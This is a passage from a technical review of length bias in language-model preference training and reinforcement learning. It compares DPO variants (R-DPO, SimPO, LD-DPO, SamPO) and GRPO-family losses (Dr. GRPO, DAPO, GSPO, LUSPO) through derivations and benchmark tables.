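The penalty on length takes the form of a bonus for the longer response. Training can't change this bonus, because the lengths in the dataset are fixed. When the longer response won, the bonus already accounts for part of the label, so the model has less left to learn from the pair. In DPO, every pair starts with a weight of 0.5 in the gradient. With the bonus and $\alpha = 0.01$, a pair in which a 400-token response beat a 100-token one starts with a weight of 0.05. If the 100-token response had won, the weight would be 0.95.

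The formula models labellers' preference for length as linear, so the 400th extra token counts as much as the first. Data from Ferrara and colleagues suggest that the preference hardly grows with the gap in length. In MultiPref, the log-odds of the longer response winning were 0.91 when it had at least 1.25 times as many words as the other, and 1.05 when it had at least three times as many. Because the linear term keeps growing with the gap, an $\alpha$ that suits small gaps is far too strong for large ones.

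$\alpha$ is also hard to choose because the right value depends on response length. Park and colleagues used 0.005 and 0.01 for dialogue and values from 0.05 to 0.5 for the much shorter TL;DR summaries. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the bonus on a pair of responses with 400 and 100 tokens is 15, and the pair's weight drops to about three in ten million, which effectively removes it from training.

### Averages instead of sums

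Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, dropped the reference model and used the average log-probability per token as the reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

The margin $\gamma$ is a positive number by which the preferred response should lead. Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ of 2.0 to 2.5 and a $\gamma$ of 0.5 to 1.5. They argue mainly that a model generates text without a reference model, so training should act on the probabilities that generation uses. After ordinary DPO, almost half of the training pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly were still ranked incorrectly by average log-probability.

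Without a reference model, the averaging is necessary. If tokens have an average log-probability of −0.5, a 400-token response sums to −200 and a 100-token response to −50. A model trained on those sums would have to overcome a difference of 150 before the longer response could score higher. When Meng and colleagues trained a Mistral 7B base model without averaging, it produced long, repetitive text, and its length-controlled win rate (explained below) fell from 21.5 to 11.9 percent. As they point out, DPO's reference model already offsets much of the effect of length, so this result doesn't show that DPO needs averaging too. The rank correlation between length and average log-probability was 0.82 without averaging or a reference, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO.

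A drawback of SimPO is that its loss has no term to keep the model close to its starting point. Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate and varied data instead, and they concede that a model could in principle reach a low loss while its text degenerates. The average also still correlates with length, at 0.34, which is about the same as before preference training.

A simpler variant, length-normalised DPO, keeps the reference model and divides each response's log-ratio by its length. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) credits it to Ahrabian and colleagues. It has become common. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of such losses, *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) applies a length-normalised loss to eight open models, and *Limite 1B* (2026) uses one with $\beta = 5$. After dividing by length, this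 $\beta$ multiplies each token's log-ratio by 0.05 in a 100-token response and by 0.0125 in a 400-token one, compared with the usual 0.1 in standard DPO.

### Discounting or sampling the extra tokens

LD-DPO, from Liu, Bai and colleagues, leaves the shorter response alone and discounts the end of the longer one. Let $\ell$ be the length of the shorter response in the pair. Both responses then get the modified log-probability

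$$\log \hat\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t \le \ell} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda \sum_{t > \ell} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. (The paper calls this factor $\alpha$; a different letter keeps it apart from the price per token.) The method is ordinary DPO at $\lambda = 1$, and at $\lambda = 0$ it ignores everything past position $\ell$. The idea is that the extra text carries a mixture of real preference and mere wordiness, and that one factor can separate them. The discount depends only on position, so an answer that builds up to its best point loses more than one that opens with it.

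*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) introduced SamPO, which counts the same number of tokens from both responses. It randomly samples as many tokens from the longer response as the shorter one contains and sums only their log-ratios. When a 400-token response is paired with a 100-token one, each token of the longer response has a one-in-four chance of being counted at a given step. The paper also considers averaging the log-ratios and multiplying by the mean length of the two responses to restore the usual scale, and finds that this removes the dependence on length about as well. Both versions assume that a random quarter of a response represents the whole, which is doubtful when one wrong number decides the label.

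### One pair under each objective

The table gives the number inside the sigmoid in two scenarios for the pair from the previous section, a preferred response of 400 tokens and a rejected one of 100. The first scenario is the same uniform shift, with every token's log-ratio up by 0.01. In the second, the last 300 tokens of the preferred response hold an explanation that the short response lacks, and training raises only those tokens' log-ratios, by 0.02 each. For SimPO, both responses start with an average log-probability of −0.5. For LD-DPO, the discount also applies to the reference model.

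| Objective | Before training | Every token up by 0.01 | Last 300 tokens up by 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO ($\beta = 0.1$) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| R-DPO ($\beta = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.01$) | 3.00 | 3.30 | 3.60 |
| SimPO ($\beta = 2$, $\gamma = 1$) | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.97 |
| Length-normalised DPO ($\beta = 5$) | 0 | 0 | 0.075 |
| LD-DPO ($\beta = 0.1$, $\lambda = 0.5$) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| SamPO ($\beta = 0.1$, mean over draws) | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |

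The uniform shift does not increase the margin under SimPO, length-normalised DPO or SamPO. Under LD-DPO with $\lambda = 0.5$, the shift and the explanation each increase it by half as much as under DPO. R-DPO gives the same increases as DPO, but it starts from a margin of 3, where the loss is nearly flat. Going from 3.0 to 3.3 lowers the loss by 0.012, compared with 0.139 for DPO's move from 0 to 0.3.

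None of the objectives keeps the whole signal from the explanation while removing the uniform shift. SamPO keeps a quarter of it. If the same total gain had been in the first 100 tokens, LD-DPO would have kept all of it, and SamPO would still have kept only a quarter.

### Measuring success with a judge that likes long answers

Automated judges tend to favour longer answers, so a raw win rate will make a correction look worse than it is. One solution is to compare only models whose answers have the same average length, as Park and colleagues did. The benchmark AlpacaEval 2 uses a statistical correction instead, introduced in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024). A judge compares the model's answer to each instruction with a baseline model's answer. A logistic regression then predicts the judge's choice, as *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, from the instruction, the model and the difference in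 length between the two answers. In simplified form:

$$P(\text{win on } x) = \sigma\big(a + b\,g(\Delta) + c_x\big)$$

Here $a$ stands for the model's strength, $c_x$ for the instruction, and $\Delta$ for the length difference. The function $g$ is zero when the answers are equally long. Setting $\Delta$ to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. If extra length adds 0.5 to a model's log-odds on a typical instruction, a raw win rate of 50 percent falls to about 38 percent after the correction.

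Controlling for length can reverse a ranking. In experiments by Meng and colleagues on Mistral 7B Instruct, CPO, another preference objective, had a higher raw win rate than DPO (28.8 percent to 24.9) but a lower length-controlled one (23.8 percent to 26.8). Length-controlled win rates also agree better with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers. *RainbowPO* reports a rank correlation of 0.98, up from 0.93 for raw win rates.

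The regression has weaknesses. If a model's longer answers win because they contain more useful material, the length term absorbs that advantage and the correction removes it. The regression also corrects only for length, so a model can still gain from headings and bullet points if the judge likes them. A developer could raise the corrected win rate by cutting short the answers that were going to lose anyway, because the regression would then attribute those losses to length. If nearly all of a model's answers are much shorter than the baseline's, its win rate at equal length is an extrapolation.

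### Results from 2024

Park and colleagues reported gains of up to 20 percent in win rate with length controlled. They had GPT-4 compare the answers of their Pythia 2.8B models with the preferred answers in the dataset, then compared models whose answers had the same average length. This differs from AlpacaEval's measure. Regularised models with a small $\beta$ had win rates close to 20 percent higher on the Helpful and Harmless dialogues, and close to 15 percent higher on TL;DR, than an unregularised model with $\beta = 0.5$ whose answers were just as long. At the same $\beta$, regularisation shortened the answers but had no significant effect on the win rate in either dataset.

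On the dialogues, ordinary DPO's win rate peaked early, but the regularised model kept improving for two epochs. It finished with a higher win rate and answers almost half as long as ordinary DPO's.

Meng and colleagues compared objectives on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. SimPO's length-controlled win rate was 3.8 to 6.4 points higher than DPO's across the four settings, while R-DPO's was within 2.3 points of DPO's in either direction. But SimPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were longer than DPO's in three of the four settings, by up to 26 percent. Meng and colleagues argue that SimPO exploits length very little because its length-controlled win rate is consistently higher than its raw rate. In their own results, however, Mistral 7B Instruct had a length-controlled rate of 32.1 percent and a raw rate of 34.8 percent. A higher length-controlled rate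 would also suggest only that SimPO's answers are short compared with the baseline's, not that they are shorter than DPO's.

Liu, Bai and colleagues ran the widest comparison of the four corrections, using the same six starting models as the previous section. Each cell shows the average token count on AlpacaEval 2, then the length-controlled win rate in percent.

| Starting model | DPO | R-DPO | SimPO | SamPO | LD-DPO |
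|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B, base | 266 / 6.7 | 198 / 7.6 | 246 / 7.3 | 259 / 8.8 | 208 / 10.4 |
| Llama2-13B, chat | 487 / 25.5 | 461 / 26.3 | 471 / 26.4 | 484 / 26.1 | 449 / 28.2 |
| Llama3-8B, base | 235 / 12.6 | 155 / 12.2 | 194 / 10.0 | 200 / 14.6 | 144 / 16.8 |
| Llama3-8B, instruct | 393 / 40.2 | 318 / 41.1 | 374 / 39.1 | 368 / 40.8 | 308 / 44.0 |
| Qwen2-7B, base | 204 / 10.2 | 168 / 8.8 | 181 / 12.1 | 187 / 10.9 | 155 / 12.1 |
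| Qwen2-7B, instruct | 437 / 35.6 | 365 / 38.9 | 430 / 35.1 | 399 / 37.1 | 356 / 40.9 |

The LD-DPO abstract reports answers 10 to 40 percent shorter than DPO's. The figures work out to 8 to 39 percent on AlpacaEval 2 and 6 to 24 percent on MT-Bench. R-DPO shortened answers about as much, and in five of the six settings it more than reversed DPO's lengthening, leaving answers shorter than before preference training. SamPO's answers were only 1 to 15 percent shorter than DPO's.

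LD-DPO's lead in win rate is less certain than it appears. Liu, Bai and colleagues tried ten values of $\lambda$ for LD-DPO but list only one setting each for R-DPO and SimPO, and tuning matters a lot here. On the Llama 3 8B base model with UltraFeedback data, SimPO beat DPO by 22.0 to 18.2 in Meng and colleagues' experiments but lost by 10.0 to 12.6 in Liu, Bai and colleagues' experiments, although both groups set $\beta$ to 2.0 and $\gamma$ to 1.0. On Arena-Hard, where the win rate has no length correction, LD-DPO and DPO were nearly level on Llama3-8B Instruct (28.0 and 27.6 percent), with answers of 485 and 560 tokens. This near tie still counts in LD-DPO's favour, because a judge biased toward longer answers should have scored it lower.

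One of their ablations is hard to reconcile with their theory that DPO lengthens responses mainly by making long preferred responses more likely. If the theory is right, discounting only the preferred responses should account for most of the reduction in length. But it cut the average from 393 tokens to 352, while discounting only the rejected responses cut it to 351. A possible explanation is that discounting a long rejected response keeps the margin small, so the pair keeps a higher weight in the gradient and training raises the probability of the short preferred response more.

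### Later comparisons

The 2024 methods have done less well in more recent tests. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) tried R-DPO in iterative DPO and found only a limited reduction in length. Subtracting a penalty directly from the reward did little better.

Ferrara and colleagues (2026) trained R-DPO and SamPO on MultiPref, with three random seeds per configuration. They measured the length of the answers and how well each model's implicit reward predicted human choices on held-out pairs. The gap in the table is the accuracy on pairs with a clear length difference minus the accuracy on pairs of similar length. Since the longer response won 73 percent of the pairs with a clear difference, a model whose implicit reward favors longer responses will have a positive gap.

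| Method | Tokens, 0.5B model | Gap, 0.5B | Tokens, 8B model | Gap, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0.13 | 378 | 0.10 |
| R-DPO ($\alpha = 0.005$) | 311 | −0.04 | 317 | −0.04 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.09 | 383 | 0.06 |
| BA-DPO, one shared bias | 341 | 0.02 | 344 | 0.03 |

SamPO's answers were longer than DPO's on the small model, and the difference was within the noise on the large one. Equal token counts stop the model from fitting the labels with a uniform shift in log-probability, but the labels still favour long answers, and the model can learn that preference in other ways. Because fewer tokens count toward the margin, each token's log-probability also has to change more to produce the same margin. That would fit the greater distance from the reference model that Ferrara and colleagues measured for SamPO.

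R-DPO removed 77 to 89 percent of the lengthening. Ferrara and colleagues overstate the result when they interpret its negative gap of −0.04 as an inverted bias, a preference for the shorter response. A reward that always chose the shorter response would be right on only 27 percent of the pairs with a clear length difference, and its gap would be far lower. The small negative gap does suggest that R-DPO discards some information in the labels.

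A stronger penalty of $\alpha = 0.02$ did worse. The small model's answers collapsed to 138 tokens, and 70 percent of them used Markdown, compared with 62 percent after DPO. MultiPref annotators favoured Markdown about as strongly as length, so penalizing length apparently led the model to use more Markdown to get a high reward. A length-controlled win rate would not correct for the extra Markdown.

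### When the extra length is worth having

A longer answer is sometimes better, so all these methods risk discarding some of the preferences labellers expressed. LD-DPO tests this most directly, because $\lambda$ sets how much of the extra text counts. On Llama3-8B Instruct, lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.5 shortened answers considerably and raised the scores on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0 shortened answers only slightly more and reduced the scores. So the extra text contained some preference information worth learning, but DPO gave it too much weight.

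The best $\lambda$ was 0.3 for Llama2-13B Chat, 0.5 for Llama3-8B Instruct and 0.6 for Qwen2-7B Instruct. Liu, Bai and colleagues conclude that more capable models are less sensitive to length. The evidence for that is weak, because there are only three models and they also differ in size and earlier training, but the spread shows that one model's setting can't simply be reused for another.

Dividing by length can also hurt performance. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* reports that adding length normalisation to its own objective significantly lowered scores on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. The division also lowers the effective $\beta$, as the paper points out, and this may account for part of the drop. Part of the drop on Arena-Hard could also come from the judge's preference for longer responses.

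Math problems have right answers, so they can be scored without a judge. Meng and colleagues tested their models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. Llama 3 8B Instruct solved 68.7 percent before preference training, 49.8 percent after DPO, 50.7 percent after SimPO and 43.9 percent after R-DPO. R-DPO did worse than DPO in three of the four settings. A per-token penalty may discourage the written steps that such problems need, though SimPO, which seldom shortened answers, also did clearly worse than DPO in two settings. Most of the lost accuracy came from preference training in general. By contrast, Liu, Bai and colleagues report that LD-DPO improved reasoning.

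Ferrara and colleagues judged the methods with a separate reward model, with mixed results. On the 8B model, the scores ranked the methods almost exactly by length, so it is unclear whether R-DPO's lower score reflects lost quality or just fewer tokens. On the 0.5B model, R-DPO's answers were 74 tokens shorter than DPO's, and the difference in score was well within the noise.

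## How GRPO's loss weights long and short responses

Dividing by length corrects a length bias in DPO but creates one in GRPO, even though GRPO's factor $1/|y_i|$ resembles the averaging in SimPO and length-normalised DPO. In GRPO, the undivided sum over a response's tokens already points toward higher expected reward. Dividing each sum by its response's length makes training maximise something other than expected reward.

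### Advantage per token

The effect is easiest to derive with one update per batch, so that every probability ratio is 1 and clipping does nothing. We can also leave out the KL term and the division by the group's standard deviation. The gradient of the GRPO objective is then

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{r_i - b}{|y_i|}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)\right]$$

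where the baseline $b$ is the group's mean reward. By a standard identity in reinforcement learning, if the model samples responses $y$ and $f(y)$ is any fixed score, the average of $f(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the gradient of the average score. The score here is $(r-b)/|y|$, so the update climbs the expected advantage per token:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r-b}{|y|}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r}{|y|}\right] - b\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\right]$$

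(The group mean includes the response's own reward, but Liu and colleagues show that this only rescales the advantage by a constant.)

If the divisor were a constant $M$, the last term would be $b/M$. The model can't change that number, so the update would just increase expected reward. Subtracting a baseline therefore normally reduces the noise in the gradient without changing its average direction. When the divisor is $|y|$, the last term favours longer responses, whether they are right or wrong, because they make $1/|y|$ smaller. For correct responses, the term $r/|y|$ favours shorter ones, and it is larger than the last term.

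Suppose correct answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and the model is right half the time, so that $b = 0.5$. The advantage per token is then:

| | 200 tokens | 800 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.0025 | +0.000625 |
| Wrong | −0.0025 | −0.000625 |

Because GRPO divides by response length, a correct response scores higher if it is short and a wrong one scores higher if it is long. Suppose a model fails a problem in 200 tokens. Moving to an 800-token success would raise the score by 0.003125, while moving to an 800-token failure would raise it by 0.001875. Padding alone would therefore produce 60 percent of the gain from solving the problem. If the divisor were constant, padding would not raise the score.

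### Per-token weights under three rules

Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), which divides every response's sum by the same constant, for example the maximum generation length. It also drops the division by the standard deviation. In the same month, March 2025, *DAPO* introduced a token-level loss, which adds up all the tokens in a group and divides by their total number:

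$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}(\ldots), \qquad N = |y_1| + \dots + |y_G|$$

Suppose a group has four responses, one right and one wrong at 200 tokens, and one right and one wrong at 800 tokens. The right responses have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1, or +0.5 and −0.5 if the advantage isn't divided by the standard deviation. The table shows the weight on each token's log-probability, with Dr. GRPO's constant set to 1,000.

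| Response | GRPO | DAPO's token-level loss | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 200 tokens | +0.00125 | +0.0005 | +0.000125 |
| Right, 800 tokens | +0.0003125 | +0.0005 | +0.000125 |
| Wrong, 200 tokens | −0.00125 | −0.0005 | −0.000125 |
| Wrong, 800 tokens | −0.0003125 | −0.0005 | −0.000125 |

Adjusting the learning rate can compensate for an overall difference in size, so the ratios within a column matter more than the numbers themselves. Under GRPO, a token in a short response counts four times as much as one in a long response. Under DAPO and Dr. GRPO, the tokens count equally, so a long response has four times the total weight of a short one. The gradient of expected reward requires this weighting, though it may look like a bias toward length.

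DAPO and Dr. GRPO weight tokens differently when response lengths change. DAPO's divisor includes the response's own length, so lengthening a response lowers its per-token weight. If the other three responses total 1,200 tokens, lengthening a wrong answer from 200 to 800 tokens cuts its per-token weight by 30 percent, compared with 75 percent under GRPO. In a group of 16 responses averaging about 500 tokens, the same change cuts the weight by about 7 percent, and the effect becomes negligible when the divisor covers a whole batch. Computing the divisor separately for each group also gives less weight per token to prompts that draw long answers. Dr. GRPO avoids both effects by dividing by a constant.

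*DAPO* gives two reasons for replacing per-response averaging with a token-level loss. Averaging within each response makes it harder for the model to learn the reasoning in long, high-quality answers. It also penalizes gibberish and repetition too weakly, since these occur mostly in very long responses. In ByteDance's training runs, per-response averaging led to what the paper calls an unhealthy rise in response length and entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The token-level loss limited both increases.

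Its effect on accuracy was small. Adding it to a recipe that already had several other changes raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, from 41 to 42 percent, the smallest gain of any step. That gain may be noise. *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a single 1.5-billion-parameter model four times on the same problems, averaging 32 runs each time as DAPO did, and the results differed by up to 1.35 points.

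### Evidence for the bias

Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. A program gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Under both methods, responses got longer as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept getting longer after the reward began to level off, while under Dr. GRPO the growth slowed. On five mathematics benchmarks, incorrect responses were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy did not drop.

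These results fit the derivation, which predicts that GRPO lengthens especially wrong answers. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the length divisor, because Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the standard deviation. That changes how much each question counts, and questions of different difficulty call for answers of different lengths. The lengths also appear only as curves, without numbers showing how much of the growth Dr. GRPO prevented.

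The comparison gave similar results on Llama 3.2 3B, which is weaker at mathematics. After the model was further pretrained on mathematical text, GRPO raised both its accuracy and its response length. Dr. GRPO curbed the growth in length. On a version of the model pretrained on question-and-answer texts, it still raised average accuracy over the five benchmarks from 0.1 to 20.7 percent.

PPO's objective sums over a response's tokens, but Liu and colleagues found that five open PPO implementations also divide the loss by response length: TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. The practice is older than GRPO. They suspect that it came from pretraining, where software packs text into blocks of a fixed length, so averaging over a block divides by a constant. In reinforcement learning, the divisor varies with the length of the response. SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero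 had both reported growing responses in their reproductions of R1-Zero. Both used PPO, but because their code shared the flaw, their results don't show that the growth was independent of GRPO's objective.

The supporting evidence from R1-Zero itself is weaker. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues compare its answers to 500 MATH questions with those of the base model DeepSeek trained it from. They measure length in characters and exclude truncated responses.

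| | Base model | R1-Zero | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
| Incorrect answers | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |

If the length divisor had caused most of the growth in response length, incorrect answers should have grown faster than correct ones, but the two grew almost equally. The comparison is rough because R1-Zero solves many problems that the base model got wrong, so each average covers different problems before and after training. Leaving out truncated responses also probably removes some of the longest failures. Still, an eightfold increase in the length of correct answers is hard to attribute to a term that favours short correct answers. Incorrect answers are longer than correct ones in both models, which Liu and colleagues attribute to hard problems needing more reasoning and producing more errors.

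### Whether difficulty sets the direction

If GRPO shortens right answers and lengthens wrong ones, training on hard questions, which produce more wrong answers, might lengthen responses, and training on easy ones might shorten them. Xiao, Gan and colleagues (2025) make this argument for models that answer questions about images in *Fast-Slow Thinking for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning*. They divided geometry problems by how often Qwen2.5-VL solved each one in eight attempts. Training only on hard problems, solved at most 25 percent of the time, made responses much longer and barely improved accuracy. Training only on easy problems, solved at least 75 percent of the time, made responses shorter and improved accuracy. They attribute the difference to the factor $1/|y_i|$, and expect the pressure toward longer responses to last until the model solves most of its training questions.

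The experiment shows that difficulty affects length, but the explanation doesn't account for how GRPO computes advantages, which sum to zero within every group. If one response in eight is correct, it gets an advantage of about +2.65 and the seven wrong ones get about −0.38 each, for a total of −2.65. On an easy question with seven correct responses, each correct one gets about +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. Correct and wrong responses have equal total weight at every level of difficulty, so a larger number of wrong answers doesn't by itself push length up.

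A simple model of stopping shows what decides the direction instead. Suppose the model ends a response with the same probability $q$ at every position, so that responses average $1/q$ tokens. Making a particular response more likely raises the log-odds of stopping in proportion to $1 - q|y|$. That is positive for responses shorter than average and negative for longer ones. GRPO multiplies this by $A_i/|y_i|$, and over a group the pushes add up to

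$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\big(1 - q|y_i|\big) = \sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{|y_i|} - q\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i = \sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}$$

The last step holds because the advantages sum to zero. If right and wrong answers have the same lengths, as in the group of four above, the remaining expression is also zero, and the model's tendency to stop doesn't change. GRPO pushes toward shorter responses if the right answers are shorter than the wrong ones, and toward longer responses if the right answers are longer. Training with a constant divisor does the same, because length is correlated with correctness in those cases.

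The two rules can disagree when wrong answers vary more in length than right ones. Suppose two right answers have 400 tokens each and two wrong ones have 100 and 900. The wrong answers are longer on average, so a constant divisor pushes toward shorter responses. GRPO pushes toward longer ones, because each token in the 100-token wrong answer has nine times the weight of a token in the 900-token one. A model that sometimes guesses quickly and sometimes rambles would therefore mainly learn to avoid quick guesses.

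This balance applies only to a tendency to stop that correct and wrong answers share. A model can also learn to behave differently after its reasoning goes wrong, because the text it has written so far looks different by then. There may be few correct answers containing such text to offset the incentive to lengthen wrong ones. Wrong answers could then grow while correct ones stay about the same length, as the derivation predicts. This effect is much narrower than a general rise in length.

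Xiao and colleagues' result may have a simpler cause. On hard problems, the successful attempts may be the longer ones, in which case rewarding correct answers lengthens responses under any averaging rule. An experiment by Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* supports this. They trained a vision-language model twice with the same loss. Its responses shrank sharply when they trained it on ViRL39K, a set of science and chart questions, but grew when they added DAPO's mathematics problems, which require more complex reasoning. They attribute the difference to the reward, although elsewhere they too say that high accuracy shortens responses and low accuracy lengthens them.

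### Training on only one side

If the balance between right and wrong answers limits the bias, training on only one kind should expose it. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) did this in *RL in Name Only?* with a simplified version of GRPO. The model samples answers, a program checks them, and training raises the log-probability of the correct ones. One variant also lowers the log-probability of wrong answers. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines a few numbers by arithmetic to reach a target.

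Under GRPO and the variant that trained on both correct and wrong answers, wrong answers first got shorter and then much longer, while correct answers grew only slightly. When the model trained on correct answers alone, correct and wrong answers stayed similar in length. So the growth required training on wrong answers, as the derivation predicts. Samineni and colleagues attribute it to dividing the advantage over a response's tokens, but they didn't test training on wrong answers with a constant divisor, so their experiment can't separate the divisor's effect from other effects of penalizing wrong answers. Wrong answers also became rarer during training, and those that remained probably came from harder puzzles. Training on correct answers alone gave lower accuracy on Countdown, at 54 percent, compared with 66 percent for training on both and 71 percent for GRPO.

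Mu and colleagues came closer to a controlled test. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already produced long reasoning. They computed advantages over the full group as usual, then trained one version only on responses with positive advantages and another only on those with negative advantages. They measured each version's accuracy with an output cap of 32,768 tokens and again with a cap of 8,192. The version trained on negative-advantage responses lost more accuracy under the lower cap, which suggests that it relied more on long outputs.

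GRPO's length bias could have caused this difference, so Mu and colleagues repeated the training with Dr. GRPO. The table shows how many points each version lost under the lower cap on AIME 2024 and on AMC 2023, an easier competition.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, negative responses only | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| GRPO, positive responses only | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Dr. GRPO, negative responses only | 4.9 | 4.2 |
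| Dr. GRPO, positive responses only | 3.7 | 2.6 |

When training uses only negative responses, nothing offsets the incentive to make wrong answers longer, so the divisor should matter more than in ordinary training. Yet removing it shrank the gap between the two versions by only 20 to 30 percent. That reduction is small enough to be noise, and the test is indirect because Mu and colleagues report accuracy rather than response length. The result suggests that punishing wrong answers increased reliance on long outputs mostly through some mechanism other than the divisor.

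### GSPO, where the balance fails

Liu, Yin and colleagues consider the length bias minor in GRPO, because the contributions of positive and negative samples roughly balance in each step. They find a larger effect in Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a 2025 variant of GRPO. GSPO's designers wanted to stabilise the training of mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. In such models the probability ratio of a single token can fluctuate a lot between the model that sampled a response and the model under training. GSPO replaces the token ratios with a single ratio for the whole response:

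$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that sampled the response, and $s_i$ is the geometric mean of the token ratios. The objective averages $s_i A_i$ over the group, with clipping. The exponent $1/|y_i|$ in $s_i$ has the same effect as dividing each response's loss by its length. It makes the gradient of $\log s_i$ equal to the sum of the token gradients divided by $|y_i|$, so every response again has the same total weight whatever its length.

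Clipping removes individual tokens from the update under GRPO but whole responses under GSPO, so GSPO drops many more tokens. Liu, Yin and colleagues also used DAPO's "clip-higher" setting, which lets probabilities rise further than they can fall. A correct response stayed in the update until its average token ratio had risen by 0.25 percent, while a wrong one dropped out after a fall of 0.2 percent. They report that clipping removed more negative samples than positive ones. Correct answers then dominate the update, and because the length divisor favours short correct answers, responses get shorter.

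They observed this in training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, that differed only in the loss. Response length grew under GRPO and collapsed under GSPO. Their remedy, Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization (LUSPO), multiplies each response's term by $|y_i|$, which cancels the divisor in the gradient. The next table compares the two methods on text-only models by average response length on validation problems and accuracy on AIME 2024.

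| Model | Tokens, GSPO | Tokens, LUSPO | Accuracy, GSPO | Accuracy, LUSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 2,611 | 3,940 | 11.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, instruct | 6,757 | 11,014 | 76.7% | 83.6% |

Removing the length divisor made responses 51 and 63 percent longer here, whereas in Dr. GRPO it made wrong answers shorter. These results are compatible because the divisor favors shorter right answers and longer wrong ones, and its overall effect on length depends on which of these effects is larger. GRPO's length bias can therefore make a model either too verbose or too brief.

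The accuracy gains suggest that GSPO had been cutting useful reasoning, although Liu, Yin and colleagues didn't compare the methods at equal token budgets. On the vision-language model, LUSPO averaged 45.6 percent over six benchmarks, compared with 44.0 for GRPO and 43.6 for GSPO, but GRPO beat LUSPO on two of them. When the added mathematics problems prevented the collapse in length, LUSPO still averaged 45.9 percent, compared with 43.6 for GSPO. LUSPO's advantage therefore doesn't depend on an outright collapse.

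### Noise from long responses

A drawback of removing the length divisor is that long responses then give noisier gradients than short ones, because every sampled token adds some randomness. He, Luo and colleagues (2025) checked this in *VL Norm* by sampling 128 responses from Qwen2.5-7B to a single mathematics problem. The squared distance between a response's gradient and the average gradient grew roughly in proportion to the response's length.

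If $V$ is the variance that one token adds, a response has a variance of about $V|y_i|$. Rules that give every token equal weight let the noisiest responses dominate the update. He and colleagues compare the rules by their coefficient of variation, which is the noise in the update relative to its average size. Under their assumptions, it is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i 1/|y_i|}} \;\text{ for GRPO,} \qquad \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i |y_i|}}{G} \;\text{ for DAPO and Dr. GRPO}$$

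For the group with lengths of 200, 200, 800 and 800, these values are 8.9 and 11.2, so DAPO and Dr. GRPO have 25 percent more relative noise than GRPO. They are equal only if all responses have the same length.

He and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on Countdown and mathematics. They held the advantage formula fixed, including the standard deviation, and changed only how the loss combines responses. This isolates the effect of the divisor, which the original comparison between GRPO and Dr. GRPO didn't do. Scores are the share of correct answers over eight samples per problem, at each run's best checkpoint.

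| Aggregation | Countdown, 3B | Countdown, 7B | Mathematics, 3B | Mathematics, 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.811 | 0.827 | 0.509 | 0.573 | 0.680 |
| DAPO | 0.800 | 0.804 | 0.505 | 0.578 | 0.672 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.781 | 0.790 | 0.502 | 0.576 | 0.662 |
| VL Norm ($\alpha = 1$) | 0.847 | 0.821 | 0.506 | 0.590 | 0.691 |

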